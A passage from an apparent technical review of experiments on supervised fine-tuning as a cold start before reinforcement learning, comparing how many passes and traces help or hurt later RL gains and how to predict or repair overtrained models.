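For RL, the team chose 3,995 problems that it had not used in the cold start. They were as hard as possible while still being learnable for the cold-started model. At roughly that difficulty, a group of rollouts is likely to include both correct and incorrect answers. The largest Qwen3 model's score on AIME 2024 then rose from 70.1 to 85.1 in 170 RL steps.

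Zhang, Wu and Li list DeepSeek, Qwen, Meta, Kimi and GLM-4.5 among the developers that use only light SFT before RL. When it released Llama 4, Meta warned that too much SFT can constrain later RL. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), the paper on CompassMax-V3-Thinking, puts more weight on variety. It says that a narrow cold start can make a model overfit to a few domains, so the developers drew problems from mathematics, code, e-commerce, dialogue and several languages, and removed near-duplicates.

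Some teams decide model by model whether to use a cold start. *R3S* (2026), a study of reasoning in several languages, used one only for DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which was much worse than the study's Qwen3 models at writing in the target languages. The Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, went straight to RL.

*Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) surveys agents that search for information over many steps. About half of the papers it covers skip the cold start for simplicity. The others use one and report steadier early training and faster learning. One of them, WebSailor, compared training with and without a cold start on complex web tasks and got much higher final performance with it. The survey leaves open how large or long the cold-start stage should be.

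Most developers' reports don't include an RL run without a cold start, so they can't show whether the cold start helped. RL raised Qwen3's score from 70.1 to 85.1 after a cold start, but that doesn't show how much RL would have improved the pretrained model. Developers may also want a cold start for reasons that have little to do with accuracy, as DeepSeek did.

### Two complete tests with opposite results

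A complete test compares four versions of one student: the original, one with SFT only, one with RL only, and one with both. *VideoAuto-R1* (Liu, Zhuge and colleagues, 2026) reports this test for Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, which takes images or video as well as text, on questions about videos. *MLToolBench* (2026) reports it for agents that use software tools to do machine-learning development tasks. The figures below are percentages of questions or tasks.

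| Student and test | Original | SFT only | RL only | SFT then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, VideoMME | 66.0 | 60.1 | 66.1 | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, MVBench | 67.1 | 64.0 | 71.2 | 64.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, VideoMMMU | 54.7 | 53.8 | 56.4 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, development tasks | 24.8 | 38.4 | 29.6 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, development tasks | 35.6 | 44.4 | 41.2 | 48.0 |

On all three video benchmarks, RL applied directly to the original model scored 2.9 to 6.9 points higher than SFT followed by RL. The gap opened before RL began, because SFT lowered every score. On MVBench, RL widened the gap, adding 4.1 points to the original model but only 0.3 to the SFT model. On VideoMME, RL narrowed it, adding 1.6 points after SFT and 0.1 without it, so the remaining gap there comes entirely from the drop during SFT.

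Liu, Zhuge and colleagues blame the traces, which they took from the public dataset Video-R1-CoT and consider low in quality. They used only that dataset, so their experiment can't separate the effect of a cold start from the effect of poor traces. They also saw little need for a cold start, since a system prompt was enough to get the right output format.

Video questions are also a weak test of imitated reasoning. In the team's tests on VideoMME, three existing video reasoning models each scored slightly higher when they answered directly than when they wrote out their reasoning first.

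The development tasks gave the opposite result. SFT alone raised the 8-billion-parameter student's score by 13.6 points, and RL alone raised it by 4.8. RL after SFT added only 0.8 points, but the student still finished well ahead of the one that had skipped SFT. The larger student showed the same pattern, but less strongly. The RL runs were short, at 100 updates on 80 tasks, so longer runs might have closed some of the gap.

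Both students also got the same RL, and the comparison didn't count the extra compute for SFT. This matters little, because SFT needs no rollouts and uses much less compute than RL, as Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) point out in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*.

In both studies, SFT moved the final model's accuracy in the same direction as it had moved the student's before RL. A drop in accuracy after SFT is therefore a useful warning sign. A rise is less informative. Zhang, Wu and Li cite work by Kang and colleagues, among others, as evidence that accuracy after SFT does not reliably measure readiness for RL.

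### Copied reflection in vision-language models

Chen, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *SFT or RL?*, found larger losses on mathematical questions about images. Their teacher, DeepSeek-R1, doesn't accept images, so GPT-4o wrote a caption for each one and R1 reasoned from the caption and the question. Another model tidied the wording, and a checking step kept only traces with correct answers.

The students imitated 25,000 of these traces before GRPO. With this cold start, an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2-VL-7B averaged 19.8 over six benchmarks, compared with 32.5 after GRPO alone. The pretrained version averaged 25.7 with the cold start and 30.7 without it.

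The researchers attribute this to "pseudo aha moments" produced by SFT. R1's traces contain phrases such as "wait" and "double-check" where the teacher reconsiders a step, and the students learned to write the phrases without reconsidering the step. Students trained with GRPO alone came to use similar phrases without having imitated R1.

But their own data suggest that copied reflection isn't the main cause. Qwen2.5-VL-3B averaged 31.8 before any SFT. Its average fell to 21.3 after SFT on 55,000 traces that contained aha moments, and to 21.6 after SFT on 25,000 traces from a set that excluded such traces. SFT on all 126,000 traces in that second set lowered it to 12.7.

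The captions are a more likely cause, because all the R1 traces depended on them. If a caption leaves out a detail of the picture, the trace will either contain a guess or omit the detail too, and a student that imitates the trace learns to reason without attending closely to the image. Chen, Tu and colleagues had already kept one geometry dataset out of SFT because its captions were persistently wrong. Poor traces are therefore as plausible an explanation here as for the video results.

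The cold start helped at first. A Qwen2.5-VL-3B student that had imitated 10,000 traces started RL with an average reward of about 0.20, against 0.05 for the student without SFT. By the end, it had reached about 0.35, while the student without SFT had reached about 0.5. In the abstract of the published version, the researchers are more favourable to SFT, saying that it can help models that struggle to follow reasoning instructions but that only a minimal amount is necessary.

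A loss of variety could also make a student start RL well but finish poorly. *POPE* (2026), a study of RL on hard problems, found that the token entropy of a student that began from SFT collapsed and stayed low throughout RL. That student solved fewer hard problems than one trained with the study's own method. Because that method gives the student guidance on hard problems, the result doesn't show how a cold start compares with plain RL.

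### RL at successive points in pretraining

A pretrained model has already imitated a huge amount of text, and whether it needs a cold start may depend on how much text it saw and what kind. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* by pretraining a one-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them from mathematical data. They saved checkpoints during pretraining and ran RL, SFT, and SFT followed by RL from each one until each run converged.

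On GSM8K, a school-mathematics benchmark, RL raised pass@1 from about 2 to about 18 per cent after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining. From 10 billion tokens of pretraining onwards, RL alone matched SFT followed by RL, although the RL-only model saw no worked solutions after pretraining.

Results from the earliest checkpoints, between 4 and 10 billion tokens, were unreliable. Some runs improved greatly while others, identical except for their random seed, hardly improved. According to a companion post, *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), the researchers ran four seeds for these checkpoints and reported the best, so the 18 per cent is closer to a best case than a typical result.

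RL alone did worse on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, where it raised scores by 5 to 10 points over the checkpoint it started from but never matched SFT or SFT followed by RL. A model four times as large scored higher before RL but gained no more from it. When the researchers added 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning to the small model's pretraining, RL alone matched SFT, so the extra text partly substituted for a cold start.

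Drawing more rollouts did little to help in a separate test on GSM8K problems that the student solved in at most 8 of 64 attempts. Final accuracy was similar with groups of 5 rollouts and groups of 64.

The number of solutions the student imitated also mattered. In the main comparison, it imitated one per problem. When it imitated all of the roughly 23 per problem in the dataset, SFT alone beat RL alone at pass@8 and pass@32. The best pass@1 came from SFT on all the solutions followed by RL. RL alone therefore matched a cold start that used one solution per problem, and only on easy problems, which doesn't show that the cold start is unnecessary.

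Bansal and colleagues also link the cold start to the dispute over whether RL only sharpens a model. RL after SFT raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32, while RL from the pretrained checkpoint raised both. They suggest that SFT had already shown the student solutions to the RL problems, so RL could only refine them. However, SFT had greatly raised pass@32 before RL lowered it. From 10 billion tokens onwards, the two routes ended about level at pass@32, so sharpening after SFT did not leave the student with less coverage.

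SFT did clearer harm outside mathematics, where it lowered scores on six general benchmarks by 4 to 8 points on average. RL left those scores almost unchanged. When the researchers averaged an SFT update and an RL update at every step, the student kept its general abilities and had the highest pass@32 of any recipe that used one solution per problem, though its pass@1 was lower.

### Whether the student can already earn rewards

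In these experiments, the higher a checkpoint's pass@k before RL, the higher it tended to be afterwards. That fits the calculation for mixed groups.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a controlled test in which RL had to teach models to produce a target sequence. One pretrained model already produced it 3.5 per cent of the time, and RL raised that to above 98 per cent. Another, Qwen2-1.5B, started at 0.3 per cent and reached only 7 per cent, even with a reward that gave partial credit. When SFT first raised Qwen2-1.5B to 8 per cent, RL then took it above 90 per cent.

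At success rates of 0.3, 3.5 and 8 per cent, about 2, 25 and 49 per cent of groups of eight would contain both successes and failures. SFT could instead suppress the target sequence, and RL then never recovered it, even in the model that had learned it easily without SFT.

R1-Zero started in the favourable range, with 15.6 per cent accuracy on AIME. On a problem it solved at that rate, a group of 16 attempts would contain both correct and incorrect answers about 93 per cent of the time.

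*Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) tested RL from several starting points in an SFT run. When RL started after 21 per cent of the SFT steps, the reward stayed at zero throughout. When it started after 43 per cent, the reward began to rise for two of the three ways of presenting the task, but stayed at zero for the third, which gave the model only the sequence of past actions.

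*ReToolSQL* (2026) trained a model to turn questions into database queries. For questions the model failed in every attempt, a teacher with extra information wrote the traces. For easier questions, the researchers used the model's own correct solutions, so that SFT wouldn't change how it handled questions it could already answer. They found RL far more effective after this cold start than without it.

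A student that can solve a problem may also get no reward because it doesn't follow the required format. *PEARL* (2026) trained models to turn word problems into mathematical programs for a solver. When Qwen3-8B-Base, which had no instruction tuning, was trained with RL without SFT first, its reward began to fall after 60 steps because it kept breaking the output format. An instruction-tuned 4-billion-parameter model reached about the same final performance with and without SFT before RL.

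Instruction tuning doesn't always teach a model the format a task needs. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B had to write diagrams of business processes in a strict notation. Its first attempts were so uniformly poor that comparing them gave RL mostly noise, even though the reward allowed partial credit. Running SFT before RL raised the final syntax score by 0.262 but the content score by only 0.036.

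Multi-turn tasks have the same problem. The model in *Think, Look, and Revise* has to call image tools, read the results and correct itself. On CVBench, a visual benchmark, it scored 75.3 per cent with RL alone, 77.9 with SFT alone and 83.8 with both.

A cold start in the wrong format can stop RL from teaching a skill. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) trained a model to write code that reproduces a chart and then to correct that code in a second turn. RL taught the model to correct itself even without a cold start, and it finished about 1 per cent behind the cold-started version. A cold start on single-turn examples improved its coding, but RL then failed to teach it to correct itself, because it handled multi-turn conversations badly. Adding multi-turn examples to the cold start fixed this.

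Many of the conflicting results can be explained by how well each model already followed the format and how often it succeeded at the task. Qwen2.5-VL could already follow the format and answer most of the video questions, so SFT could improve it only a little, and imperfect traces could harm it. SFT greatly helped the 8-billion-parameter agent, which had been failing three quarters of its tasks.

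### Gains that stay on the training problems

A cold start can also raise the reward during RL without improving the model on new problems. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) ran 300 GRPO steps on a benchmark for agents, starting from either the original Nemotron 3 Nano 4B or a copy that had imitated an expert's solutions. The copy earned a higher reward in training but scored no better on the validation tasks than the model without SFT.

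They suspect that SFT and RL used too much of the same material. The expert's traces were solutions to the same tasks that RL then trained on, so the student may have learned patterns specific to those tasks, which RL strengthened. Bansal and colleagues also used the same questions in both stages. The Qwen team avoided this overlap by choosing RL problems that the cold start had not used.

The traces can also resemble one benchmark too closely. In *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, the cold start helped most on PathVQA, the benchmark most similar to the traces. On benchmarks unlike the training data, the cold start lowered the average from 28.94 to 25.05. The researchers left it out of their main experiments because they expected clinical questions to differ from the training data.

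## Experiments on training longer on the same traces

A developer using a cold start has to choose the number of epochs, or passes the student makes over the traces. Later epochs add no new solutions, but they keep raising the probability of the old ones, and accuracy on new problems often keeps rising. Many teams therefore start RL from the SFT checkpoint with the highest accuracy. Several groups have tested this practice by saving checkpoints at different points in one SFT run and giving each the same RL.

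### More passes, then the same RL

Aphale and Liu trained two pretrained coding models, Qwen2.5-Coder with 3 billion parameters and DeepSeek-Coder with 6.7 billion, on short traces from a teacher, Gemini 2.5 Flash, for 5,000 programming problems of medium difficulty. They saved checkpoints of each student after 1.0 to 5.8 passes over the traces. They then trained each checkpoint with 400 steps of GRPO, using eight rollouts per group and rewarding only programs that passed every unit test.

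RL used about 1,100 problems per model, none of which appeared in SFT. The researchers had a student checkpoint from the middle of the SFT run try each candidate problem 16 times, and kept the problems it solved between 1 and 14 times. The test set was 40 problems from HumanEval+, a benchmark of short programming tasks. The figures below are averages over three random seeds.

| Student | Passes | Entropy before RL (nats) | pass@1 before RL | pass@10 before RL | Best pass@10 during RL | pass@10 after RL |
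|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 1.0 | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0.663 | 0.806 | 0.597 |
| Qwen 3B | 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.660 | 0.750 | 0.643 |
| Qwen 3B | 2.9 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.655 | 0.671 | 0.594 |
| Qwen 3B | 3.8 | 0.171 | 0.173 | 0.675 | 0.608 | 0.566 |
| Qwen 3B | 5.8 | 0.120 | 0.187 | 0.700 | 0.481 | 0.553 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 1.0 | 0.399 | 0.351 | 0.838 | 0.861 | 0.841 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 1.9 | 0.274 | 0.383 | 0.860 | 0.891 | 0.884 |
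| DeepSeek 6.7B | 3.8 | 0.285 | 0.413 | 0.852 | 0.881 | 0.870 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 5.8 | 0.185 | 0.413 | 0.854 | 0.888 | 0.875 |

More SFT raised the Qwen student's pass@1 from 0.151 to 0.187, but the best pass@10 it reached during RL fell from 0.806 to 0.481. The checkpoint that scored best before RL was therefore the worst one to start from. In one seed, the student with one pass over the traces kept improving until step 250, while the student with 5.8 passes peaked at step 50, when it was first tested. The DeepSeek student's checkpoints, however, all finished close together, and their order by pass@10 was the same before and after RL.

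The test has 40 problems, so each is worth 2.5 points, but the larger difficulty is that the last two columns of the table disagree. The researchers drew 20 answers per problem during RL and 128 for the before and after columns. Extra passes hurt in both measurements, but the gap between one pass and 5.8 passes shrinks from 0.325 during RL to 0.044 in the fuller test, which is less than two problems. The best Qwen student in the fuller test is the one with 1.9 passes. The two measurements are hard to reconcile, because the 5.8-pass student scored higher in the fuller test (0.553) than at its best during RL (0.481). RL also lowered the pass@10 of all five Qwen students.

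Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models, starting from Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Mistral NeMo (12 billion) and Qwen3 (4 billion), and averaged accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks. Mistral's accuracy after SFT kept rising for up to four passes, but its accuracy after RL stopped improving after two. With Qwen3, SFT raised accuracy well above the pretrained model's, yet more passes led to lower accuracy after RL. In some cases, RL on a pretrained model without SFT did substantially better than RL after SFT. For each recipe, they ran RL at least four times and reported the best result, which favours recipes with erratic outcomes.

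In most of their experiments, two passes over half of the traces gave better results than one pass over all of them, both after SFT and after RL, although both used the same amount of compute. Kang and colleagues (2026) repeat this finding in the abstract of the version published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

An appendix to the 2025 version seems to report the opposite for Llama 3 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. In one comparison, students trained more times on fewer traces scored 8.75 points higher after SFT but gained less from RL. In another, students trained once on each trace scored 5 points lower after SFT but 5.94 points higher after RL.

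These results are compatible if a second pass over the traces helps and further passes do harm. Some of the repeated runs in the appendix also used a higher learning rate, which makes each pass change the student more, so repetition may not be the only cause of the harm. The appendix covers only one benchmark, compared with seven in the main comparison.

### Why extra passes might block RL

Aphale and Liu blame a shortage of groups that contain both successes and failures. At a success rate of 0.083, half of all groups of eight fail entirely, and Aphale and Liu treat that rate as a threshold below which RL stalls. In one seed, the 5.8-pass Qwen student's pass@1 fell to 0.020 by step 200 of RL, a rate at which about 85 per cent of groups would contain only failures. The DeepSeek students started at 0.351 or higher and stayed well above the threshold.

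This can explain why a student fails to improve, but not why this one got worse. Its pass@1 was 0.187 at the start of RL, a rate at which only about 19 per cent of groups would fail entirely, but it had more than halved to 0.085 by step 50. The threshold also doesn't identify the failing checkpoints in advance. Aphale and Liu write in their workshop abstract that it classified both models correctly before any RL. However, every Qwen student started at about twice the threshold, and the one that did worst started highest.

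Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the RL gradients directly in *When RL Fails after SFT* and found a different problem. They trained EvoLM-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model whose pretraining data excluded the test benchmarks, on 100,000 mathematics traces and compared checkpoints after 2 and 32 passes. They used an earlier checkpoint as an undertrained comparison.

| Student | Training loss per token | Entropy (nats) | MATH-500 pass@1 (%) | MATH-500 pass@4 (%) |
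|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undertrained | 0.178 | 0.281 | 9.7 | 23.4 |
| 2 passes | 0.111 | 0.184 | 15.2 | 30.5 |
| 32 passes | 0.002 | 0.024 | 15.8 | 27.0 |

A loss of 0.002 per token means the student typically gives the teacher's next token a probability of about 99.8 per cent, so it would reproduce a 500-token training trace word for word in about a third of its attempts. At a loss of 0.111, it would almost never do so. After thirty more passes, the student had nearly memorized the traces. Its single-attempt accuracy hardly changed, but it gained less from four attempts because they were more alike.

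The 2-pass student's average over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 10.8 to 20.0 after RL. The 32-pass student started higher, at 11.8, but reached only 17.5 after identical RL.

The extra passes also moved the student's weights much further from the pretrained model, with extreme changes in a small share of them. RL then changed the weights far less than SFT had, so it was very unlikely to undo the damage. During RL, the 32-pass student had larger gradients than the 2-pass student, but its weights moved less and its reward improved less.

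The weights can move little despite large gradients because the optimiser, AdamW, divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so a larger gradient doesn't produce a larger step. Steps in different directions also cancel out. Liu and colleagues think the overtrained student is in a sharp region of parameter space, where small changes in the weights change its behaviour a lot. They call the result a loss of plasticity, meaning that RL can no longer improve the student much.

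Liu and colleagues' student received a strong training signal but couldn't improve from it. A shortage of mixed groups wouldn't explain this, so the failure is different from the one Aphale and Liu describe.

### Predicting the result before paying for RL

A single RL run in Kang and colleagues' study took up to five days, so a quick test for picking the right checkpoint would be valuable. Accuracy after SFT is a poor test. In a set of Llama 3 students, Kang and colleagues found that those who scored higher after SFT also tended to score higher after RL, but accuracy after SFT explained only 43 per cent of the variation in accuracy after RL.

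They propose two replacements. The first, held-out loss, is the imitation loss on teacher traces that the student has not trained on. It typically falls at first and then climbs as the student memorises its training set. The climb can be steep even while accuracy is still rising. Suppose two next steps are equally good, and the student gives each a probability of 0.5. The training trace uses one of them, and after many passes the student gives that one 0.99 and the other 0.01. On a held-out trace that uses the other step, the loss on that token rises from 0.69 to 4.6. Held-out loss may therefore track RL gains partly because it rises sharply when a student loses alternatives that RL could have used.

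The other replacement is pass@64, which Kang and colleagues estimated from 256 answers per problem. They chose it because they lean towards the view that RL mainly sharpens what a model can already do.

They tested both on students trained with different numbers of traces and passes. A rank correlation of 1 means a predictor put the students in exactly the right order. To compute R², they fitted a straight line to some of the students and measured how much of the variation among the rest the line explained.

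| Predictor | Llama 3, rank correlation | Mistral, rank correlation | Llama 3, R² | Mistral, R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after SFT | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Held-out loss | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Average of held-out loss and pass@64 predictions | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.72 |

Both are clearly better predictors than accuracy, but the comparison uses only 16 Llama 3 students and 10 Mistral students, and the R² for Mistral varies widely depending on which students the fit includes. Kang and colleagues left out Qwen3 because its students performed fairly similarly after RL whatever SFT they had received. Held-out loss also can't be used to compare students that imitated different kinds of traces, because each kind would need a different held-out set.

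Pass@64 predicted RL results less well for Aphale and Liu. Their Qwen students all scored between 0.897 and 0.932, and the rank correlation between pass@64 and the best pass@10 in RL was 0.57. The students solved almost all of the 40 coding problems at least once in 64 attempts, which left little room for their scores to differ. Seven mathematics benchmarks, some of them hard, leave more room. Pass@*k* is probably more useful when *k* is small enough that the students still fail a good share of the problems.

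Aphale and Liu prefer entropy, which they can measure without generating any answers. Their rule rejects a student whose average entropy is below 0.18 nats, a cutoff they set after looking at the Qwen results. Across the 15 Qwen students (five checkpoints in each of three seeds), the best pass@10 during RL had a rank correlation of 0.69 with entropy before RL and −0.75 with pass@1 before RL. But the students differ mainly in how many passes they made over the traces, so any measure that rises or falls steadily with the number of passes would show a strong correlation.

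The cutoff works poorly even on the seed Aphale and Liu used to set it. It rejects the 1.9-pass student, at 0.163, and accepts the 3.8-pass student, at 0.192, which did worse. In their slides, they credit the method with choosing the 1.9-pass student over the 5.8-pass one, for a gain of 0.090 in pass@10, but the cutoff would have rejected the 1.9-pass student.

The 0.18 entropy figure doesn't transfer to DeepSeek either. The DeepSeek student trained for 5.8 passes averaged 0.185, and the spread between seeds means at least one of its three runs was below 0.18, yet the student finished second best of four. The DeepSeek student with the highest entropy finished last. Aphale and Liu limit the 0.18 figure to Qwen and claim only that lower entropy signals higher risk, which their DeepSeek results don't support.

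They also suggest monitoring entropy during RL and stopping a run if it drops by more than half between steps 10 and 150. This rule would have stopped the 2.9-pass and 5.8-pass Qwen runs and saved 62.5 per cent of their RL compute. Entropy at step 10 was the best predictor they found, with a correlation of 0.82, so a short trial run of RL may be more informative than any measurement of the SFT checkpoint.

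### Repairing an overtrained student

Aphale and Liu tried two ways to rescue an overtrained Qwen student, with one seed each, and both failed. One was to add a KL penalty to GRPO, which they tested only at a weight of 0.01. The best pass@10 fell from 0.527 to 0.461 for the student trained for 5.8 passes, and from 0.824 to 0.684 for the student trained for one pass. The penalty discourages drifting from the starting checkpoint, so it is unlikely to restore variety that SFT has already removed.

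The other fix was label smoothing, a change to SFT. The training target put 90 per cent of the probability on the teacher's token and spread the other 10 per cent evenly over the whole vocabulary. Before RL, the student trained for 5.8 passes had a pass@1 of 0.600, more than three times that of any other Qwen student. Its best pass@10 during RL was 0.214, the lowest of these students. Pass@10 can't be lower than pass@1, so the student's pass@1 must have fallen by at least 64 per cent within the first 50 steps.

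Aphale and Liu argue that smoothing raises entropy by making irrelevant tokens more likely, whereas RL needs several plausible tokens. They may be right, but their formal argument also implies that smoothing should lower pass@1, which tripled in this experiment. The result at least shows that a student can have high accuracy and high entropy and still collapse in RL.

Liu and colleagues had more success with a method called Rejuvenation, which edits the weights before RL begins. It first averages the overtrained student with the pretrained model it came from:

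$$\theta_{\text{fused}}=\alpha\,\theta_{\text{SFT}}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{base}}.$$

With the default of $\alpha=0.5$, fusion halves every change SFT made to the weights, including the extreme ones, without changing its direction. If SFT moved a weight from its pretrained value of 0.10 to 0.90, the fused weight is 0.50.

The method then fully restores a small number of neurons to their pretrained values. To choose them, it runs the pretrained and overtrained models over the same teacher traces and finds the positions where their entropies differ most. These tend to be connecting words that steer the reasoning rather than calculations. At each of these positions, it estimates how much each neuron contributes to the score of the next token, and it selects the top 1 per cent.

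The table gives average scores for EvoLM-4B. The mathematics column covers five benchmarks, and the other column covers three multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge.

| Student before RL | Average before RL | Average after RL | Mathematics after RL | Multiple choice after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 passes | 9.1 | 17.0 | 20.0 | 14.1 |
| 32 passes | 10.0 | 14.9 | 17.5 | 12.2 |
| 32 passes, averaged | not reported | 17.0 | 19.3 | 14.8 |
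| 32 passes, averaged and reset | 5.4 | 17.5 | 19.7 | 15.3 |

The repaired student scored about half as high as the overtrained one before RL but overtook it afterward, so accuracy before RL predicted the wrong ranking. On mathematics, though, the repaired student only caught up with the student that had stopped at two passes. Its lead over that student comes from the multiple-choice tests, where the scores mean little because every student is below chance. Two of the tests offer four options and the third offers up to ten, so random guessing would average about 20%. The gains there may come from giving answers in the expected format more often.

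Averaging accounts for 2.1 of the 2.6 points gained. The evidence for the reset is weak, because resetting 0.5 per cent of neurons instead of 1 per cent gave 16.7, lower than averaging alone, and Liu and colleagues chose the 1 per cent setting on the same benchmarks they report.

They also repaired Qwen3-8B for customer-service tasks in which the model uses tools to handle retail requests. After RL, the moderately trained student scored 78.3 per cent, the repaired one 77.0 and the overtrained one 70.3. On airline requests, which the model had not trained on, the overtrained student scored highest at 19.9 per cent, followed by the repaired one at 17.5 and the moderately trained one at 16.1.

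Stopping SFT earlier, as Li and colleagues propose, would be simpler and use less compute than training for 32 passes and undoing half the change. Liu and colleagues object that early stopping requires knowing when to stop, which in practice often means running RL from several checkpoints. Their repair is most useful to someone who is given an overtrained model and its pretrained version but can't redo the SFT.

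### Skills that extra passes erase

Extra passes can also weaken a student on problems that differ from the ones in its traces. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) measured this with a card game in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*. The student sees four playing cards and must use each card once in an expression that equals 24. In training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In a second test they count as 11, 12 and 13, so a student should do well only if it has learned arithmetic and not just the training rule.

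The experiments used an 11-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and for Llama, RL started from many checkpoints along the SFT run, numbered up to 1,600. Under the training rule, accuracy kept rising and the loss on unseen hands kept falling. Under the changed rule, accuracy peaked early, at around checkpoint 140, and then declined. The held-out loss did not reveal this decline. Held-out traces of the same kind as the training traces can reveal memorisation, but not the loss of a more general skill.

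RL restored part of the lost skill, but only when it started from checkpoints 420 to 1,200, where the student solved roughly 40 to 80 per cent of problems under the training rule. Jin and colleagues used PPO for this run, and they argue that PPO needs a reasonable balance of successes and failures. Starting RL with no SFT could lower scores under changed conditions, because the student was too weak to earn useful rewards.

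RL may help here because it rewards any correct answer the checker accepts, while SFT trains the model only toward the one in the trace. With four sixes, for example, both 6 + 6 + 6 + 6 and 6 × 6 − 6 − 6 equal 24. If the teacher wrote the first, each pass of SFT makes the second less likely, although it is also correct.

After RL, the student rarely did better under the changed rule than it had at its early SFT peak. Jin and colleagues conclude that RL mostly restores what the student lost during later SFT. But they found the peak from scores on the changed-rule test itself, so the peak score is partly luck, and a developer who doesn't know how future problems will differ could not find the peak that way.

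The pattern also appeared outside the game, in Qwen2.5 models trained on a public set of mathematics traces and then with RL. Scores are averages over six benchmarks outside mathematics, including science questions, instruction following and safety. The 7-billion-parameter student peaked at 55.3 during SFT, fell to 51.1 by the end of it, and recovered to 54.6 after RL. The 3-billion-parameter student fell from 46.4 to 42.0 and recovered only to 43.6. RL restored about 85 per cent of the loss in the larger model and 36 per cent in the smaller one.

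Like Liu and colleagues, Jin and colleagues looked for the cause in the weights. A weight matrix can be broken down into a set of directions and a strength for each. The strengths stayed nearly constant through both SFT and RL, while the directions rotated, and the rotation rose and fell with the loss and recovery of the skill. Liu and colleagues saw the weights grow, but only after 32 passes, far more training than most students get.

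### How many passes are too many?

The best number of passes varies widely between studies. Kang and colleagues' Mistral student stopped benefiting after two passes, and their Qwen3 student did better with little or no SFT. *From SFT to RL* (2026), a study of models that look for security flaws in software, found that RL did much worse without a cold start. But starting RL after five passes instead of three lowered pass@1 by 9.1 per cent and sharply reduced pass@8.

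*Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems* (2026) found that 8 to 10 passes over the traces gave the best starting point for RL on a model that checks building plans against regulations. Students trained for 4 or 6 passes improved during RL but ended up weaker than those trained for 8 to 10. Students trained for 12 or 14 were the strongest before RL but gained almost nothing from it.

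These numbers aren't directly comparable because the amount of training in a pass varies. Liu and colleagues trained their moderately trained student on 100,000 traces twice, for a total of 200,000. Aphale and Liu trained their most heavily trained student on 5,000 traces 5.8 times, for a total of about 29,000, with a higher learning rate. The effect of one more pass depends on how many different traces there are and how strongly each one changes the student, so a recommended number of passes is of little use without the rest of the training setup.

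The studies agree that accuracy after SFT usually keeps rising, or at least holds steady, after more SFT has stopped helping the final model. They also agree that the extra passes make the student's attempts more alike. Whether that damages RL depends on the student. DeepSeek-Coder, which started RL more than twice as accurate as the Qwen model, lost almost nothing after 5.8 passes. A stronger student may therefore tolerate more repetition, though one comparison between two models can't establish this.

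The models whose sizes these studies report have 3 to 12 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion. The problems were also short, and most students' responses were limited to between about 1,000 and 8,000 tokens. A much larger model will usually solve more problems before RL, which should protect it, but it may also memorise traces in fewer passes, and none of these experiments shows which effect is larger.

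## Experiments on how many traces to use before RL

A developer can give a student more SFT by repeating the traces already collected or by asking the teacher for new ones. New traces may contain methods the student has never seen, but they cost money, and some researchers think that "less is more" and large sets are unnecessary. Ye and colleagues and Muennighoff and colleagues, who are usually cited for this view, trained students on small, carefully chosen sets and got accuracy comparable to that of much larger ones. However, they measured accuracy after SFT, which is a poor predictor of the student's accuracy after RL.

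### Accuracy before RL and the room left for it

Ding and colleagues ran the largest test of the claim. Their main student was Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model, and the teacher was DeepSeek-R1. The SFT sets ranged from 1,000 to about 889,000 mathematics traces. They saved checkpoints during each SFT run and trained each checkpoint with RL on about 62,000 problems, using DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips problems whose rollouts are all right or all wrong. They tested on six public benchmarks after removing any problem that closely resembled a training problem. This left 2,157 problems, about 61 per cent of them from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

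They split the final result into two parts:

$$A=P_{\text{SFT}}+H.$$

$P_{\text{SFT}}$ is the checkpoint's accuracy when RL starts. $H$ is its headroom, the most accuracy RL could still add, which Ding and colleagues call plasticity. Their sum, $A$, is the ceiling, the accuracy the student would approach with unlimited RL.

Nobody can run unlimited RL, so they fit an S-shaped curve to the accuracy they measured during each run and read the ceiling off the curve:

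$$P(x)=P_{\text{SFT}}+\frac{A-P_{\text{SFT}}}{1+(x/C)^{-B}}.$$

Here $x$ is the RL compute used so far in exaFLOPs ($10^{18}$ arithmetic operations), $C$ is the compute at which RL has gained half of the headroom, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. A few fits also include a jump at the start of RL.

For the student trained for 7,200 SFT steps on the largest set, $P_{\text{SFT}}$ was 77.3, $A$ was 84.0, $C$ was 16 and $B$ was 1.6. The curve gives this student a score of 80.7 after 16 exaFLOPs of RL and 82.3 after 32. The student needs about 100 exaFLOPs to gain 95 per cent of its headroom.

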